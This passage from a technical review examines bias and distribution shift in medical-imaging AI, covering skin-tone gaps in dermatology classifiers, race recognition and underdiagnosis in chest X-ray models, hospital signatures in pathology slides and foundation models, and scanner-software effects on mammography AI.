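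Other recent work does find a gap between lighter and darker skin. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology for Darker Skin* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images and found significantly lower sensitivity and specificity for melanoma on types III–VI than on lighter skin. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) used a dermatologist's ratings to evaluate SkinGPT-4, a vision-language model built for dermatology, and found a difference of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 18 studies, found a pooled AUC of about 0.88 and reported that accuracy tended to be lower on types IV–VI.

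These findings are compatible with the ones above. A model can be less accurate on dark skin and lose even more accuracy on unfamiliar diseases. Few datasets have enough dark-skinned patients with confirmed diagnoses to measure the two effects separately.

### Doctors working with a classifier

A model that is equally accurate on all skin can still widen the gap between patients with light and dark skin if doctors use it differently for the two groups. Groh and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care doctors and 270 other physicians from 39 countries. Participants saw photographs from a set of 364 covering 46 diseases, mostly rashes, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. They then saw a classifier's suggestion and could add it to their list, move it to the top or ignore it.

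Without help, dermatologists included the right diagnosis 38% of the time and primary-care doctors 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin (types V and VI) than on lighter skin (types I to IV). Primary-care doctors who reported seeing mostly or only White patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin.

Participants received suggestions from one of two classifiers. The first was a real network that was correct 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin types. The second was the same network, but the researchers had secretly replaced 65% of its wrong answers with correct ones to simulate a better future system. On the eight main diseases, the real network raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors.

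Help from the classifier widened the primary-care doctors' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points. The researchers' regression implies that these doctors still improved on dark skin, but by about three points, compared with eight on light skin. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that the classifier's prediction prompts doctors to consider a disease they cannot rule out, and that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. They did not test this explanation.

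The experiment shows that checking a model's accuracy by skin type is not enough to predict its effect on patients. The results may not hold in practice, because the doctors worked from a single photograph, could not question the patient, and were told the right answer after every image. Reversing the order of the three on-screen buttons also made doctors nine percentage points less likely to put the model's suggestion first.

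### Ink, rulers and the 2019 ISIC challenge

Skin images also contain shortcuts unrelated to skin colour. Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they plan to remove, so ink is more common beside suspicious lesions. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues compared images of lesions with and without surgical ink. They found that a commercial network's specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly classified as harmless, was 84% without ink and 46% with it.

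Rulers are another possible explanation, because doctors tend to measure lesions that worry them. Daneshjou and colleagues found no correlation between rulers or markings in the Stanford images and correct predictions by ModelDerm or the HAM10000 network, but DeepDerm was less accurate when markings were present (r = −0.20). DeepDerm may treat markings as a sign of cancer, which would lower its accuracy because most of the lesions in the set were benign. Markings cannot explain its poor results on dark skin, because fewer of those images had them.

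The drop in balanced accuracy from 82.0% to 58.8% in the 2019 ISIC challenge, mentioned earlier, had several causes. Balanced accuracy gives each diagnosis equal weight, so a change in how common the diagnoses were could not have caused the drop by itself. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that diagnoses absent from the training data were especially difficult and that image artefacts helped or hurt depending on the diagnosis.

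### Products and the patients in their tests

None of the experiments above measured harm to patients. They used stored photographs, and only one of the three classifiers in the Stanford study, ModelDerm, was available to the public online.

Google announced DermAssist in 2021 as a phone tool that suggests possible skin conditions from three photographs and a few questions. It had a European CE mark, and its design grew out of a research model that Google had trained on American telemedicine cases. Rikhye and colleagues tested a later, related model, so their results for 63 patients with skin types V and VI are informative about Google's approach but do not show how well DermAssist itself performs.

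DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light on a lesion and analyses the light that returns, so it does not depend on a photograph. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized it in January 2024 to help primary-care doctors decide whether to refer a patient. The agency also required the company to do further testing after launch in patients who represent the American population, because some groups had contributed few melanomas to the original studies. Melanoma is rare on dark skin, so a trial before launch can enrol many dark-skinned patients and still find too few cancers to estimate sensitivity.

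In the prospective PROVE-AI study, a melanoma algorithm detected 96.8% of 95 melanomas and wrongly flagged about 63% of the other lesions. However, 96% of participants were White, so the study could not give a useful estimate of the algorithm's accuracy for anyone else. There is even less evidence for smartphone apps. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a 2026 European review which found that skin apps were widely available but often lacked strong clinical validation, a clear regulatory status or evidence from diverse users.

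## Chest X-ray models that infer race, and fairness at a new hospital

Unlike a photograph of a skin lesion, a chest X-ray does not show skin colour, and radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from one. In 2021 and 2022, researchers reported that neural networks can, and that networks trained to detect disease in X-rays miss more illness in some groups of patients than in others. Researchers disagree about whether the first finding explains the second. In later experiments, some training methods closed these gaps at the hospital that supplied the training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals.

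### Recognising race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They treated race as a social category, not a biological one. They used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR (Boston), CheXpert (Stanford) and Emory University (Atlanta), and tested each network on all three collections. The AUCs for identifying Black patients were as follows:

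| Trained on | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

By comparison, the pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues tested never had an AUC above 0.82 on a single hospital's patients. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients in chest CT scans and mammograms. The AUC for CT scans was 0.96 at the training source and 0.87 to 0.90 elsewhere, and the AUC for mammograms was 0.81.

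The researchers then tested what the networks might be using to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and disease labels alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65. Among patients with no disease in their X-rays, the networks were as accurate as before. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers also clipped the brightest pixels, where bone shows up. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR.

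Filtering the images did not isolate the signal either. A high-pass filter keeps fine texture and removes broad shapes. Networks still recognised race in images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. A low-pass filter, which does the opposite, reduced accuracy substantially only when the images were badly degraded. When the researchers divided X-rays into a 3 × 3 grid, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was nearly as informative as the whole image.

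Equalizing disease distributions had a larger effect than the other controls. A network trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR balanced this way had an AUC of 0.75. Some of the drop may be due to a smaller training set, since balancing a dataset often means discarding images. Even so, this result is more consistent with disease being a partial explanation than the other results are.

The finding also does not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately at new institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The researchers concluded that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

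*Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the X-ray study, warned that if a model used race to misclassify Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images would have no way of noticing. This is a reason to check a model's errors separately for each group, though it is not evidence that any model behaves this way. Gichoya and colleagues say their study did not establish new disparities in performance.

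### Underdiagnosis in some groups

The main evidence of disparities in chest X-ray models came from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. One of the labels was "no finding", meaning that the X-ray had none of the listed diseases. They defined the underdiagnosis rate of a group s as

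P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, s)

where Y = 1 if the true label is "no finding" and Ŷ = 1 if the network predicts it. The underdiagnosis rate is therefore the share of ill patients whom the network marks as healthy. Such a mistake could be serious if a hospital used the network to decide which patients a doctor sees first.

On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. On CheXpert, the rate was highest for women and patients aged 20 to 40. On the NIH collection, it was highest for men and patients over 80. But that collection had few patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying.

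Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, later measured such gaps on MIMIC-CXR. The largest gaps, between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, reached 30 percentage points.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, meaning that the networks marked a smaller share of healthy patients in these groups as ill. If the networks had simply been less accurate on these groups, both rates should have been higher. The researchers took this as evidence of a selective bias toward labeling these patients healthy, and suggested that the networks were amplifying doctors' own tendency to underdiagnose them.

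### How differences in prevalence can cause the same gap

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in their reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, that the experiment could not support this conclusion. The groups differed in age and in how often they were ill. In CheXpert, 9% of X-rays of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% for Black women under 40. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used one threshold for everyone, which Bernhardt and colleagues pointed out should produce different error rates when groups differ so much.

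Prevalence shift alone would not change the error rates. But a network that can estimate a patient's age from an X-ray can adjust its scores to the prevalence in that age group, just as the pneumonia networks could adjust theirs to the prevalence at each hospital.

Suppose a network does this perfectly and predicts "no finding" whenever the probability is above 25%. For a woman in the 9% group, the rest of the image must favour "no finding" by a factor of 3.4 to reach that threshold. For a woman in the 21% group, a factor of 1.25 is enough. If illness looks the same in both groups, and the strength of the evidence in the images follows a normal distribution that gives an AUC of 0.86 within each group, the results are:

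| | 9% have no finding | 21% have no finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients marked healthy (underdiagnosis) | 6% | 18% |
| Healthy patients marked ill (overdiagnosis) | 52% | 27% |
| Share of "no finding" predictions that are wrong | 56% | 49% |

The underdiagnosis rate is three times as high in the second group, and the overdiagnosis rate is lower, although every label is correct and the network's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The inverse pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observed therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned doctors' biases. The last row also fits their data, in which "no finding" predictions were more reliable for women than men, and for younger people than older ones.

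Biased labels, which Bernhardt and colleagues call annotation shift, are a separate problem. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so if doctors had overlooked disease in one group, the training and test labels would contain the same errors. A network that reproduced the errors might appear fair, and one that detected the overlooked disease would appear to make mistakes, as with skin images that dermatologists label by eye. These apparent mistakes would count as overdiagnosis, so they can't explain the high underdiagnosis rates in the study. The labelling software also made mistakes. In an earlier check against radiologists, CheXpert's "no finding" label had an F1 score of only 0.76.

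Reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds can address differences in prevalence, but not biased labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already objected to setting a separate threshold for each group. Small groups have too few patients to set one accurately, the number of thresholds grows quickly as groups are combined, and racial categories have unclear boundaries. They also argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when prevalence differs, because an ill patient whom the network marks as healthy may lose access to care whatever the statistical reason. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the consequences could be equally harmful. They argue only that the study could not identify the cause of the gaps, and do not claim that the networks were fair.

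### Encoding race and using it

To test whether a disease network's internal features encode race, researchers usually train the network to detect disease, freeze everything except its last layer, and replace that layer with a new one trained to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, the features encode race, but the network isn't necessarily using race to detect disease.

Training a new last layer on a disease-detection network's features can reveal that race is available in them, but not whether the original last layer relied on race to detect disease. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. For example, a network could have two features, u and v, that vary independently and by the same amount. Its disease score is u + v, and a new last layer can predict race from u − v. Both predictions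 need both features, but the two scores are uncorrelated, so the disease score contains no information about race.

The researchers also resampled the test images from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR to correct for differences between groups in age, disease prevalence and other characteristics. The gaps in error rates shrank but did not disappear. This supports Bernhardt and colleagues' argument that the make-up of the test set caused part of the gaps, but it leaves the rest unexplained.

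Some of the remainder may come from how staff take the X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues had found that networks could still recognise race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, but settings can vary even on the same machine. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, reports that these settings affect a network's predictions of race, and that limiting their influence reduces underdiagnosis bias. This is only a partial explanation, but it suggests how a network could encode race and have unequal error rates without using race itself. If one group's X-rays were more often taken with a particular setting, a network could associate that setting with the group and also be less accurate on those images.

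### Closing the gaps at the training hospital

Yang and colleagues tested whether networks that encode more demographic information also have larger fairness gaps. (*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a similar method.) They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four tasks: detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a pneumothorax, and recognising X-rays with no finding. For each network, they measured two quantities:

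- Encoding: the AUC of a simple classifier trained to predict age, sex, race, or sex and race together from the network's frozen features.
- The fairness gap: the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom the network missed. They compared the oldest and youngest adults, women and men, Black and White patients, and Black women and White men.

Networks that encoded demographics more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a pneumothorax. This is better evidence that networks use demographic shortcuts than encoding alone, because it connects encoding to diagnostic errors. It does not prove cause and effect, because a third factor, such as the settings Lotter studied, could increase both.

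The researchers compared ordinary training with five alternatives. ReSample balances how often each group appears in training. GroupDRO minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over f: max over g of E[L(f(x), y) | g]

DANN adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the main network's features, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. CDANN does the same while taking the diagnosis into account. The last method averages the network's weights over the course of training and does not use groups.

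With ordinary training, the networks' miss rates for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Training with GroupDRO or DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC, and results were comparable for other diagnoses and groups.

The corrections made other measures worse. In the "no finding" task, networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age, and lower F1 scores. Some conflict between calibration and equal error rates is unavoidable when groups differ in prevalence. In the example above, the network was perfectly calibrated for both groups, and its underdiagnosis rates were 6% and 18%. Making those rates equal would require raising or lowering one group's scores, so the same score would no longer mean the same probability of disease in both groups.

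### The same networks at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other collections: CheXpert, NIH, PadChest, SIIM (another American set) and VinDr from Vietnam. Networks with a high AUC at the training hospital generally had a high AUC elsewhere too. Fairness was much less predictable. The researchers examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic:

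| Relation between the gap at the training hospital and the gap elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Correlation of at least 0.5 | 8 |
| Positive but weaker | 3 |
| Negative | 5 |

For fluid around the lungs, the gap between age groups at the training hospital had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap elsewhere, so a network that was fair in training was very likely to be fair elsewhere. For pneumothorax, the same correlation for the gap between Black women and White men was −0.50, so the networks that looked fairest in training tended to be less fair elsewhere. CheXpert was the only external collection that recorded race, so all the results on race come from a single pair of hospitals.

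The gap at a new hospital depends on the old gap and on how much each group's error rate changes:

new gap = old gap + (change for group 1) − (change for group 2)

A network trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no finding had almost the same underdiagnosis rate for women and men on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of about 3 points.

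A hospital buying a model usually has to choose before it has test results from its own patients. The researchers therefore compared eight rules for choosing a network using only data from the training hospital. They first discarded networks whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary one. For each rule, they then took the chosen network's fairness gap at a new hospital and subtracted the smallest gap any network had there.

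Across 42 settings, choosing the network whose features encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes this information, did best. The researchers report p-values as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but these appear to reflect the 1,000 resamplings in their analysis, since 42 settings alone could not produce values that small. The p-values are evidence that the difference is consistent, but they indicate little about its size.

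### Why a correction depends on the training data

A training method can equalize errors only for the patients in its training data. If f(x) is a network's disease score and c the threshold, the share of ill patients it misses in group g is

P(f(x) ≤ c | y = 1, g)

This depends on how ill patients in that group look at a particular hospital. Suppose that younger patients at the training hospital have milder disease, which is harder to see. If the scores of ill patients in each group follow a normal distribution, and the average for younger patients is half a standard deviation lower, a correction might raise younger patients' scores by that amount. At a new hospital where younger patients are as severely ill as older ones, the correction would create a gap:

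| Share of ill patients missed | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, uncorrected | 16% | 31% |
| Training hospital, corrected | 16% | 16% |
| New hospital, uncorrected | 16% | 16% |
| New hospital, corrected | 16% | 7% |

The higher scores would also cause more false alarms among healthy younger patients. A network that encodes little about age is less able to learn this kind of adjustment, which may be why networks with low encoding transferred better. But it would still miss more cases in any group whose disease is harder to see.

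Removing demographic information is also not always possible or desirable. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers can isolate race in X-rays, since it persists through heavy filtering and cropping. Yang and colleagues used a linear classifier to measure how much demographic information models encode, and it could miss information that a more flexible classifier would find. They also point out that sex directly affects breast cancer risk, so a model for that disease should take it into account. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, recommends in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that hospitals with enough data train models on their own patients.

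### Vision-language models

More recent models that learn from X-rays and text together have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) evaluated one on MIMIC-CXR and found that underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. Its 2024 preprint also reports significantly higher underdiagnosis rates for some groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women. The gaps by skin tone in SkinGPT-4, described in the previous section, suggest that the problem extends beyond X-rays.

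As in the 2021 study, groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. Differences in prevalence could therefore explain part of these gaps too, but we can't tell how much from the error rates alone. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between encoding and use to large pretrained X-ray models. All of these studies used stored images.

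## Signals from laboratories and machines in tissue slides and mammograms

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and many laboratories now scan the slides so that software can analyse them. Laboratories prepare and scan slides slightly differently, and neural networks can use these differences to identify the laboratory, much as they can identify the hospital from a chest X-ray. Mammograms also vary with the equipment. In one British screening programme, a software upgrade on the X-ray machines roughly tripled the share of women whom a commercial AI system would have recalled for further tests.

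### How a slide picks up traces of its laboratory

Technicians freeze the tissue, or preserve it in formalin and embed it in paraffin wax. They then cut it into very thin sections and stain them with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most other structures pink. A scanner turns the stained slide into a very large digital image, and software usually divides the image into small squares called patches.

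*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) describes how each step of preparing and scanning a slide affects the image. Freezing and formalin distort tissue in different ways. The colour of a stain depends on its recipe and on how long the slide sits in it. Scanners differ in calibration and resolution, and image files differ in compression. Hospitals also treat different patients, so some of the differences between their slides are biological.

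### Camelyon17 and a fifth hospital

Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists examine these nodes to see whether the cancer has spread. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for testing models under distribution shift, includes a version in which a network takes a patch of 96 × 96 pixels and predicts whether the central 32 × 32 pixels contain any tumour.

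*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) and *Domain adaptation using optimal transport for invariant learning using histopathology datasets* (2023) give the sizes of the sets. The last column shows the average accuracy of the ordinary networks that the WILDS researchers trained:

| | Hospitals | Slides | Patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 | |
| Internal test | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 | 93.2% |
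| Validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 | 84.9% |
| External test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 | 70.3% |

Half the patches in each test set contain tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The networks lost about half of their margin over chance at the fifth hospital. Prevalence shift can't explain this drop, because the share of tumour patches is the same in each set. WILDS cites earlier work suggesting that staining is the main difference between hospitals in similar datasets.

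The internal score is probably too high, because the test patches come from the same slides, and therefore the same patients, as the training patches. The external score is based on 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides from one hospital, so it is weak evidence of how far accuracy would fall at a typical new hospital.

Accuracy also varied between training runs that used the same data and method but different random starting points. The standard deviation was 5.2 percentage points on the internal test and 6.4 at the fifth hospital, where runs one standard deviation below and above the average would score about 64% and 77%. If a new training method is tried only a few times, a gain of five points may therefore be due to chance.

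### Recognising the hospital in The Cancer Genome Atlas

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public archive of more than 20,000 slide images, along with genetic and clinical data. More than 140 institutions contributed tissue. Researchers have used it to train networks that predict mutations, survival and much else from a slide, often without testing them on any other data.

Howard and colleagues trained networks on slides from six types of cancer to identify which institution had submitted each slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics had an average AUC of 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of the networks' ability to identify the institution from slides.

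The usual remedy is colour normalisation, which adjusts every slide to a common palette. It reduced the networks' ability to identify the institution, but the average AUC stayed above 0.850 for every method and every cancer type. Normalisation corrected some differences in average colour but left differences in texture largely intact.

To isolate the effect of staining, the researchers took slides from 69 patients at a single institution, the University of Pittsburgh, and artificially changed the staining of 23 of them. A network identified the altered slides perfectly. After the most effective normalisation, which converted the slides to greyscale, its AUC was still 0.934. Removing colour also probably discards some biological information.

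Recognising the institution helps a network predict anything that varies between institutions. In TCGA, that includes cancer stage, ancestry and many mutations. Howard and colleagues measured the effect with two kinds of cross-validation. In both, they divided the data into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. In the standard version, slides from one institution could appear in both the training and test parts, while what they call preserved-site cross-validation kept all of an institution's slides in the same part. For the preserved-site version, an optimisation program assigned institutions so that the parts had similar shares of patients with each characteristic.

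| Prediction | Cancer | AUC, sites mixed | AUC, sites kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Three years without progression | Squamous cell lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous tumour type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

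Across 58 characteristics, the average AUC fell by 0.069 when the training and test data came from different sites. The networks had predicted 56 of the characteristics better than chance in the standard test, but could no longer do so for 20 of those 56. Colour normalisation reduced this loss to between 17.5% and 26.8%, depending on the method.

A lower score with separate sites could mean that the network had relied on the institution, or that it had learned real signs but failed to recognise them under an unfamiliar stain. The pattern of losses favours the first explanation for many of the characteristics. Features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade and the distinction between lobular and ductal breast cancer, lost little or no accuracy, although the stains were just as unfamiliar. Accuracy also held for two genetic features of colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations and microsatellite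 instability, which earlier models had predicted accurately in outside data. However, some of the mutations that the network could no longer predict were rare, so chance may explain part of those losses.

The researchers also looked at the University of Chicago, the only institution whose breast cancer slides came mostly from patients of African ancestry. Networks trained on other Chicago slides wrongly assigned African ancestry more often than networks trained on none. This is consistent with the networks having linked the Chicago stain with ancestry, but only three of the 20 patients in the comparison had European ancestry.

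*Biased data, biased AI* reports a similar result for 8,579 TCGA slides. The internal features of a network trained on everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and those of a network trained on TCGA cancer types with 86%. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each site code in the archive stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A network that recognises the cancer has therefore already narrowed down the possible codes, which makes the higher figure hard to interpret.

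### Large pathology models and their robustness scores

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a vast number of slides, usually without diagnosis labels. The model converts each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding, and patches that share the features it has learned to detect have similar embeddings. A developer can then train a small classifier on the embeddings. If the embeddings mainly reflect which hospital the slide came from, every classifier that uses them has the same problem.

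Ten such models were the subject of *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025). The researchers took 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres, and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch among the embeddings. Their robustness index is

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

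with both counts added up over all patches. An index above 1 means that closeness depends more on the cancer type than on the centre. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with an index of 1.2. Its predecessor, Virchow, had 0.93, and the lowest of the widely used models, Phikon-v2, had 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83% for the cancer type.

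De Jong and colleagues then examined the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its neighbours. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which they had slides from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about one in five of the neighbours responsible for a wrong label would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time, which links the centre to particular mistakes.

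A larger benchmark followed in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025). PathoROB covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, and all 20 models tested on it had robustness deficits. Its index ignores neighbours that match a patch on both class and centre, since these don't reveal which of the two brought them together:

R = (same class, other centre) / (same class, other centre + other class, same centre)

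This index runs from 0 to 1, so its values can't be compared with the earlier ones. For example, if 20 of a patch's 50 neighbours match it on both class and centre, 18 on class only and 12 on centre only, the first index is 38/32, or about 1.2, and the second is 18/30, or 0.6.

PathoROB scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a paper on prostate slides. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the hospital could still be identified from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one of its examples, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue in training. Correcting the colours and the embeddings reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

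The company Aignostics helped develop PathoROB and uses it to promote its own model, so other measures are useful. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) introduces one, which ranked 20 models in much the same order on three benchmarks. The differences between models are therefore unlikely to result from the peculiarities of a single set of slides.

More recent work tries to repair the models themselves. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports raising the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. In *Contrastive fine-tuning*, researchers used slides of 46 kinds of tissue that a laboratory had stained in 13 ways and digitised on seven scanners. They trained each model on images from ten of the stains and five of the scanners, teaching it to produce similar embeddings for the same spot of tissue, whatever the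 stain or scanner, and different embeddings for different spots. Seven models scored between 0.47 and 0.86 on the index before fine-tuning and between 0.84 and 0.91 afterwards.

The researchers also used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep, so those scores are not an independent test. Better evidence comes from 38 other classification tasks, on which the average AUC rose for all seven models. On PathoROB's own images, the average accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier changed by no more than half a percentage point, so a large gain in the index does not guarantee a similar gain in diagnosis.

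### A software upgrade that tripled recalls

Breast screening programmes X-ray large numbers of women, few of whom have cancer, and recall those with suspicious images. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI system on stored mammograms from 55,916 women screened by a British regional programme between April 2016 and March 2019.

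With the threshold fixed in advance, the system would have recalled 48.3% of women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. Choosing a new threshold using local data lowered the system's figure to 13.0%, still well above normal practice.

The recall rate rose about threefold after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. This software turns the X-ray detector's signal into the image that a radiologist or an AI system sees. The change in the images is the likely cause of the rise, because cancer could not plausibly have tripled in the same population.

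A modest shift in the scores can have this effect because the threshold is in the tail of the distribution. If the scores are normally distributed and 4% of women are above the threshold, an upgrade that raises every score by a little under 0.6 standard deviations will put 12% above it. The order of the scores stays the same among women screened with the new software, and so does the AUC. Raising the threshold by the same amount fully corrects the error, but no threshold can do that if an upgrade also changes the order.

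De Vries and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each software version. The system would then have recalled 277 of 303 women (91.4%) whose cancer the screening programme had detected, and 47 of 138 (34.1%) with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear result. The radiologists had found all 303 cancers in the first group, so the system could not have outperformed them there. It might have helped some of the 47 women with interval cancers, but nobody recalled them on its advice, and further tests might not have found all of their cancers.

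Later studies found the same problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 British sites, without affecting care, and had to recalibrate the threshold because of a distribution shift. The Swiss study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reported that result for one commercial system on three devices.

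Some developers already adjust for this. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each of two British centres to choose a local threshold, and said it would do the same before clinical use. That many cases are enough to estimate a recall rate of 5% to within about half a percentage point, and recalls can be counted without waiting for diagnoses. But the threshold suits only the machines and software in use when it was chosen.

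### Comparing scanners across types of image

Changing scanners affects model performance more for some kinds of image than for others. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance in Medical Imaging*, divided seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer. They trained networks on images from one manufacturer and tested them on images from that manufacturer and another, repeating each experiment ten times. The average change in AUC was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-rays and −0.02 for CT. They suggest that CT is least affected because its settings are more standardised, whereas MRI has many settings that alter the contrast between tissues.

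Averaging the published results within each dataset gives a less tidy picture:

| Task | Type of image | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate tumour | MRI | −0.16 |
| Breast cancer stage | MRI | −0.03 |
| Enlarged heart and related conditions | X-ray | −0.07 |
| Kidney tumour | CT | −0.06 |
| Malignant lung nodule | CT | −0.04 |
| Head and neck tumour | CT | −0.02 |
| Papillomavirus in throat cancer | CT | +0.01 |

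Performance fell less on breast MRI than on kidney CT, and the high average loss for MRI comes mostly from a single result. A network trained on prostate scans from Siemens machines had an AUC of 0.791 on other Siemens scans but 0.505, about chance, on scans from other manufacturers. The other manufacturers' scans were also harder to classify, since even a network trained on them reached only 0.692. The experiment shows that the loss varies widely between tasks, but two MRI datasets and one X-ray dataset are too few to rank MRI, X-ray and CT. The patients may also have differed between manufacturers.

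### The worst-scanner argument

One response to these signals is to train a model to ignore which scanner produced an image. In *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome*, Moyer and Golland (2021) argue that a model that does this perfectly can perform no better than it would on the least informative scanner.

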